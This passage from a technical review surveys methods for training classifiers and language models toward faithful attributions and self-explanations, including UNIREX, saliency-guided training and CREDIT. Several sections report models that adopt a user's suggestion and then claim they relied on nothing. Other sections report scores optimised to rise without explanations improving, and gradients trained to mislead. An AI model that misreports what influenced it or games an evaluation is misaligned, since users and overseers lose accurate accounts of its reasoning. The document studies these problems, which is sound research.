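| Human highlights | yes | 0.232 | 0.249 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Human highlights, inverted | yes | 0.242 | 0.357 | 20.5 | 93.5 |

The paper's main result is that UNIREX beat the strongest baseline by 32.9% on a composite of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. UNIREX wins because the baseline classifies badly, with 81.3% accuracy on SST. The baseline scores higher on the faithfulness part of the composite, with an average of 0.68 over the five datasets against 0.53 for UNIREX. It is a pipeline whose classifier sees only the selected words, so its sufficiency is perfect by design.

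The comparison with integrated gradients also depends on the number of steps. Chan and colleagues used three steps in their main experiments because 50 would have made training too slow. Using 50 steps on an ordinary classifier gives most of the improvement in comprehensiveness that faithfulness training gives with three. UNIREX keeps a clearer lead on sufficiency when the extractor shares layers with the classifier. A trained extractor also explains a sentence over 100 times as quickly as 50-step integrated gradients.

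The two rows for the separate extractor are the most informative. In both, the extractor learned only from human highlights and agrees with them about equally well. Adding the faithfulness losses more than doubled comprehensiveness, so the improvement must come almost entirely from changes in the classifier. The classifier may now really rely on the words that people highlight. If so, the explanations did become more faithful, but the classifier they explain is different from the one trained without those losses.

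Training on inverted highlights, which treat the words annotators left unmarked as the important ones, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.242, slightly above the result for the real highlights, and accuracy was still 93.5%. A classifier that judged reviews by the unmarked words should make many more mistakes. More likely, it learned to lose confidence when certain words were missing, while classifying whole reviews much as before. The poor sufficiency score of 0.357 reveals the problem, which is a good reason to report both measures. Integrated gradients also beat random scores on both measures after the same training, so the choice of words still mattered.

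Optimising one measure doesn't reliably improve the other. When Chan and colleagues trained the shared version with only the comprehensiveness loss, comprehensiveness rose to 0.350 but sufficiency was 0.310, much worse than the 0.113 with both losses.

Chan and colleagues also applied the SST models to other tasks without further training. At detecting hate speech on Stormfront, the shared version had an F1 of only 4.5 but a sufficiency of 0.062, compared with 0.245 for integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier. They conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks even when accuracy doesn't. This is possible, since an explanation of a bad classifier can be faithful. However, comprehensiveness was also low, at 0.110, and a classifier whose confidence hardly changes whichever words are removed would produce both numbers.

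### Masking the words with small gradients

Saliency-guided training uses neither highlights nor an extractor. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted gradients to be close to zero for irrelevant words. At each step, their method sums the derivatives for each word's embedding and finds the words with the lowest sums. It replaces each of these with the nearest earlier word that ranked high. If "plot" and "but" rank lowest, "Dull plot but superb acting" becomes "Dull dull dull superb acting". Training then lowers

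$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered text and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two texts. The gradient only decides which words to replace, so training doesn't need second derivatives. It still needs twice the memory, and an epoch on an image dataset took 75 seconds instead of 24.

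For their text experiments, Ismail and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network that predates BERT. These are their results for integrated gradients before and after the change in training. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Random scores | Sufficiency | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.265 → 0.306 | 0.056 | 0.054 → 0.002 | 0.294 |
| FEVER | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.005 → 0.004 | 0.003 |
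| e-SNLI | 0.099 → 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.461 → 0.419 | 0.366 |

The method clearly helped on film reviews. On the other two datasets the changes were small, and random scores still had better sufficiency than integrated gradients. Ismail and colleagues suggest that texts reduced to their top-scoring words were too short for the test to work properly.

When Chan and colleagues tried the same method on BigBird, sufficiency improved on all five datasets but comprehensiveness got worse on three. This makes sense, because training for an unchanged output after replacing the low-ranked words is very close to training on sufficiency, while comprehensiveness was left out of training.

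Ismail and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to checking faithfulness itself. They generated ten sets of time series with known informative features and measured how well attributions identified those features, compared with random scores from the same model. For a convolutional network, saliency-guided training improved precision for all six attribution methods. For a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and most text generators, it lowered precision for five of the six. The data were artificial number sequences rather than sentences, but the transformer result is a reason to doubt that the benefit extends to language models.

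### Raising both scores without changing the explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues asked how much the two scores could rise without the explanations improving. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. A system can easily tell texts reduced to a few words from whole ones, so it can treat whole texts normally and respond to shortened texts in whatever way raises the scores.

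If a classifier's confidence on the full text is $c$, the best possible comprehensiveness is $c$ and the best possible sufficiency is $c - 1$, so comprehensiveness minus sufficiency can never exceed 1. On film reviews and yes-or-no questions, optimisation raised the average difference from a small fraction of that maximum to most of it. Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness, because classifiers were often already confident on the selected words. Task performance stayed the same on three of the five datasets and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other two. The explanations of whole texts also stayed essentially the same. Random explanations, once optimised, scored higher than ordinary explanations from LIME or integrated gradients.

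One objection is that this was deliberate, and that honest training wouldn't lead to the same result. Hsia and colleagues answer that a good benchmark should still work when people try hard to do well on it. Efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, for example, led to real progress in recognising images. Their paper doesn't test UNIREX, but the result with inverted highlights suggests that ordinary training on the scores can partly lead to the same problem.

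The attributions themselves can also be misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained models whose gradients mislead while their predictions stay nearly the same. Removal methods such as LIME and SHAP have a similar weakness.

### A valid test and a good score

Masked fine-tuning and training on erased inputs also change how a classifier responds to missing words, but unlike optimising a faithfulness score, they don't reward any particular attribution. The difference is clearest when a text contains more than one piece of evidence.

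Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb plot and moving acting" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an attribution ranks "superb" first. The remaining words are still clearly favourable, so an accurate classifier might give them a probability of 0.90. Training on erased inputs would leave it there, but the comprehensiveness loss with a margin of 1 lowers it until it reaches 0.35. The classifier therefore improves its score by judging the remaining words less accurately.

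The two kinds of training therefore have opposite effects on how the model treats texts without the top-ranked words. This may be one reason many scores got worse when Hase and colleagues trained on erased inputs, while UNIREX's scores rose.

A test can still be invalid when its inputs are familiar to the model. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which judges an explanation by whether a second model can recover the predicted label from the selected words. This second model trains on randomly masked texts, so gaps are familiar to it. EVAL-X is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by selecting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Yet explanations could pass by selecting words typical of the predicted label, without any information about how the classifier had reached its prediction, because EVAL-X tests only whether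 the words support the label.

A method can also score well on some measures because of its design alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a faithfulness test that checks only completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the right total. Integrated gradients passes this test by design, and so would a method that divided that total among the words at random.

A developer who wants both a valid test and good explanations should therefore train the classifier with random removals, then freeze it before comparing or improving attributions. Optimising an extractor against a frozen classifier can still raise the score by exploiting the classifier's odd responses to particular fragments, but not by changing the classifier.

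### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies still use the two scores to compare different models, as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* does with pruned models. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses attributions, some from Llama-3-8B, to guide the training of RoBERTa classifiers, and reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside accuracy. Crothers and colleagues warned against comparing models this way. They prefer to call the property "sensitivity to iterative masking", which does not imply faithfulness.

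*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* puts more weight on validity. It argues that most attribution methods explain models that were never trained to make the explanations reliable for intervening on them. Steerling-8B was trained on masked text from the start to avoid this problem.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checks its measures against evidence from outside the removal test before using them in training. It studies chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, and adds hints to questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The check uses only questions where the hint changed the answer, because a faithful chain of thought should mention such a hint. The paper then tests whether its measures rank two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, in the same order as how often they mention the hints. After this check,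 it uses gradient-based measures as its main ones and attention masking as a supplement.

This is a better basis for a training target than a removal score alone, but comparing only two models is a weak check, since a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The check would also have to be repeated after training, because a measure that agrees with outside evidence on an ordinary model may stop agreeing once a model has been trained to optimise it.

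## Attributions as labels for models that explain themselves

Instead of using an attribution as a loss, a developer can use it as the correct answer to a question. The developer computes the attribution first and writes it out as text, such as "hate" or "the hint changed my answer". A language model then learns to produce that text when someone asks what influenced an output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the loss as

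$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M}, q)\mid q\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model to explain, $q$ is a question about it, $T$ is the attribution procedure, and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the procedure's answer.

The label $T(\mathcal{M}, q)$ is a fixed piece of text, so no gradient passes through the attribution. Training needs no second derivatives, and the procedure can include steps such as picking the top word, which blocked the gradient in UNIREX. As in amortised attribution, the developer computes each attribution once instead of at every training step. Training also can't lower the loss by changing the attribution, as it can with a comprehensiveness loss. But the model's behaviour may change as it learns to explain itself, and the labels then describe an earlier version of the model.

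### One influential word

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* took its labels from leave-one-out, with the marker "REDACTED" in place of the removed word. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", the top-ranked word might be "hate". The label then took one of three styles:

- Attribution names the word: "hate".
- Redaction repeats the text with the marker in place of the word: "I REDACTED waking up early".
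- Counterfactual swaps in a word that should change the prediction: "I love waking up early". The Tulu-2 models proposed these words themselves.

To test an explanation, the researchers edited the text as the explanation indicated and gave it to the model in a new session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the predicted label changed. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training.

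| Model and style | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Topic of news headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| 7B, redaction | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
| 13B, attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| 13B, redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
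| 13B, counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Fifteen of the 18 scores rose. The scores look low partly because redacting one word is often not enough to change a prediction. The attribution labels for tweets passed the test only 34% of the time with the 7B model and 30% with the 13B model. Tweets fall into just two classes, so if redacting any single word changes the prediction, redacting the leave-one-out word should too. The trained models, at 30% and 26%, were therefore close to the limit for one-word explanations.

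The attribution style carried over best to new settings. When the 13B model could list any number of words, its score on tweets rose from 0.234 to 0.435, although it had trained only on single words. Training on tweets also raised its scores by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on headlines. The other two styles did poorly on new tasks.

A model trained only to name influential words also became better at redacting and rewriting tweets. The rewriting result is the most informative because the labels and the redaction test use the same marker, while a rewritten tweet contains only ordinary words. The model's reaction to the marker therefore can't explain the improvement in rewriting.

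The gains on the other two datasets are harder to interpret. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy, but after attribution-style training, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on headlines and from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs, while it rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on tweets. If training also made the model less certain, removing a word would change its predictions more easily, and its explanations would pass the test more often without being better.

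### A copy that explains a fixed model

Li and colleagues avoided such changes by keeping the original model fixed and training a copy to explain it. The labels can't go out of date, but the copy learns to describe the original rather than itself.

In the input-ablation task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". Each label recorded whether the answer changed when the hint was removed, and what it changed to. The answer changed in about half the training examples. After training on these labels, Qwen3-8B predicted both parts correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same labels. Without this training, Qwen3-8B was correct 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

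Li and colleagues take the copy's lead as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. A simpler explanation for this task is that the copy started with the same knowledge as the original, so it could work out what the original would say without the hint by answering the question itself. That helps it predict the hint's effect but doesn't require any insight into how the hint worked.

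Their other two tasks concern the network's internals. In one, the label records what happens when the software replaces an internal vector with one from another sentence, for example when a vector from a sentence about Rome is put into a sentence about Paris. The Qwen3-8B copy again did better than Llama, 64.0% to 54.1%. In the other, models described what kind of text activates an internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The closely related Llama-3-8B did this about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, which suggests that similarity to the original matters more than being the same model.

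### CREDIT: removing a source and asking again

Suppose a user suggests an answer and the model agrees. The model may have given that answer anyway, or it may have borrowed it from the user. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, train models to tell the user which it was. Their method, CREDIT, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question that comes with outside information, such as a user's suggestion. It ends with a line that names any information its answer depended on, or says "none".
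2. The software removes the information and samples four new answers.
3. It rewrites only the final line to match the result. The model's reasoning and answer stay as they were.
4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four new answers matches it. It counts as non-influential if the model gave a different answer, or if at least three of the new answers match the suggestion. When exactly two match, the software drops the example. Suppose a user suggests that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the television series *Dallas*, and the model agrees. If the model says "Bobby Ewing" all four times without the suggestion, the suggestion counts as influential.

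Training used user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the model names influential information, and how often it correctly leaves out non-influential information. Guessing scores 0.50, as does always naming the information or never naming it. These are the results for user suggestions:

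| Model | Small test set (105 questions) | Large set (1,708 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.53 → 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.79 |

Zhou and colleagues also tested eleven frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, with the same instruction but no training. These models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on the large set, where CREDIT scored 0.79 to 0.81. Nine of the eleven named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

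A much simpler rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, does about as well on this measure, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89. On the large set, it beat CREDIT for both DeepSeek models. The rule works because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. However, users learn nothing new from it, because they can already see whether the answer matches the suggestion.

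The more useful test covers only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule scores exactly 0.50. On the large set, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy on these answers from 0.52 to 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.61 to 0.75 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. These gains are stronger evidence than the headline figures that the models learned to tell answers that depend on the suggestion from answers that only agree with it.

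### What the model had to learn from

In controls on Qwen3-8B, training on labels shuffled between examples gave a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on the small test set, so learning to write the final line was not enough to explain the improvement. Telling the untrained model to name only information that changed its answer gave 0.51. Training on labels based on one new answer instead of four gave 0.83, so a quarter of the sampling gives most of the benefit.

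Training the model to admit influence in its reasoning didn't make its final line more accurate. The researchers used the same labels but added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final line. This comparison was unfair at first because the training examples kept the model's original final lines, which often wrongly said "none". Leaving those lines out of the loss gave almost the same figures, 0.73 and 0.50.

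The reverse, training on the answer and the final line but not on the reasoning, worked and gave 0.88. Training on the final line alone failed because the model usually stopped writing an answer.

The models might just have learned to report whether they know the answer. To check, Zhou and colleagues asked the untrained models whether they knew it and used a low probability of "yes" to predict influence. On the two larger question sets, this method did 0.11 to 0.17 worse than CREDIT on agreeing answers, even with the best threshold chosen afterwards. Still, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence fairly well, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect.

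### Partial transfer and remaining errors

CREDIT also helped with some kinds of information that were absent from training. On the small test set, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 when the suggested answer appeared in a metadata tag, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be an expert. On differently worded versions, these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Qwen3-8B barely improved, from 0.62 to 0.63, on notes in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model).

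Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at recognising other sources. Its balanced accuracy for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

When a prompt contained two sources with conflicting answers, the three main models' scores improved from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. But when the influential source was another AI's answer, the Qwen models named it in only 8% to 9% of cases.

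Across six types of information, Qwen3-8B still made 339 errors in 2,121 responses after training. Of these, 197 omitted an influential source and 142 credited one that had made no difference. In almost all of the 142, the answer agreed with the source. For example, the model credited a user for saying that Monopoly has 32 houses, although it gave the same number all four times it answered without the suggestion. The *Dallas* example shows an omission, in which the model adopted "J.R. Ewing" and then claimed to have relied on nothing.

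The model often drafts its final line while reasoning. Because training left the reasoning unchanged, the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of these responses after training, up from 2% before. In one case, the reasoning attributed the answer "Fidel Castro" to a metadata tag, but the final line was "none". A reader who sees both cannot easily tell which is right.

Asking the model again without the information is also more accurate than relying on its statement. One extra answer reproduced the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to make each label. CREDIT is useful when a user sees only one response, or when each answer has so many sources that removing them one at a time would take too long. ContextCite needs no training but requires extra runs for every response.

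### Rewarding a model for admitting influence

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) supervise the reasoning instead of the final statement. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, the simulator, reads these and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the first model rewrites its reasoning to mention the cue, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction from the simulator. Training then makes the faithful version more likely and the unfaithful one less likely.

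With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the simulator's detection rate for influential cues on SNLI rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Rewriting was also much faster than reinforcement learning, which samples several versions of the model's reasoning and favours those that score well. On exam questions, rewriting took two hours to reach a level that took reinforcement learning more than ten.

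The improvement depended on the kind of cue. Hase and Potts combined the detection and false-alarm rates into a score out of 100. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. CREDIT has a related limitation because its definition labels a user's suggestion non-influential if it makes the model switch to an answer that the user didn't suggest.

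*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels by inserting text instead of removing it. In one example, the model answers a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the word was influential, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

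The researchers first trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between its answers and the word's actual influence rose from about 0 to 0.54, but the model still didn't mention those words when it explained its decisions freely. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning a word only if it had been influential, which produced a correlation of 0.54 between influence and mention. For Qwen3-8B, the correlations were 0.55 for the yes-or-no answers and 0.40 for mentions. They also used hints such as a teacher's opinion, but the paper gives the same pair of figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so those results are hard to interpret.

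Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels once, from the model before training. They warn that part of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to match these labels, a shift they didn't measure. CREDIT's training labels have the same weakness, but Zhou and colleagues recomputed influence from each trained model's own answers before scoring that model.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a version of this reward and got only 0.51, but their training examples were too unbalanced for this to be a fair test of Cheah and colleagues' method. About 79% of the responses involved no influence, so a model that never named a source already received most of the reward.

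### Which family gives the best labels

Removal suits this use because it defines whether a source mattered by how the model behaves without it. Removing a whole source also avoids much of the out-of-distribution problem, since a question without a user's suggestion is still an ordinary question, whereas a tweet containing "REDACTED" is not an ordinary tweet. The labels still depend on how many new answers are sampled and how many must match. Redundant sources are a problem, as they are for leave-one-out in general. If a user and a search result suggest the same wrong answer, both may be labelled "non-influential".

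A replacement label has to specify the substitute because the result depends on it. Changing "hate" to "love" will probably change a tweet's predicted sentiment, but changing it to "dislike" probably won't. The counterfactual style includes the new word in the label. Hase and Potts also trained on broader rewrites, such as asking the same question about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. Training on these improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from changes in the model's answers, not its reasoning.

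A gradient gives each token a score, but it doesn't provide a cutoff above which a source matters, so a developer would have to choose one. If the baseline for integrated gradients differs from the input only in the user's suggestion, completeness makes the scores of the suggestion's tokens add up to the removal effect, but two forward passes give that number directly. Gradients are better suited to labels that name the most influential word, since these need only a ranking.

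None of these five studies compares gradient labels with removal labels. The Tulu-2 study would be easy to adapt for this by using a gradient method instead of leave-one-out to choose the influential word, and keeping everything else the same. The test should include the counterfactual rewrites, because grading only by redaction would favour labels that came from redaction.
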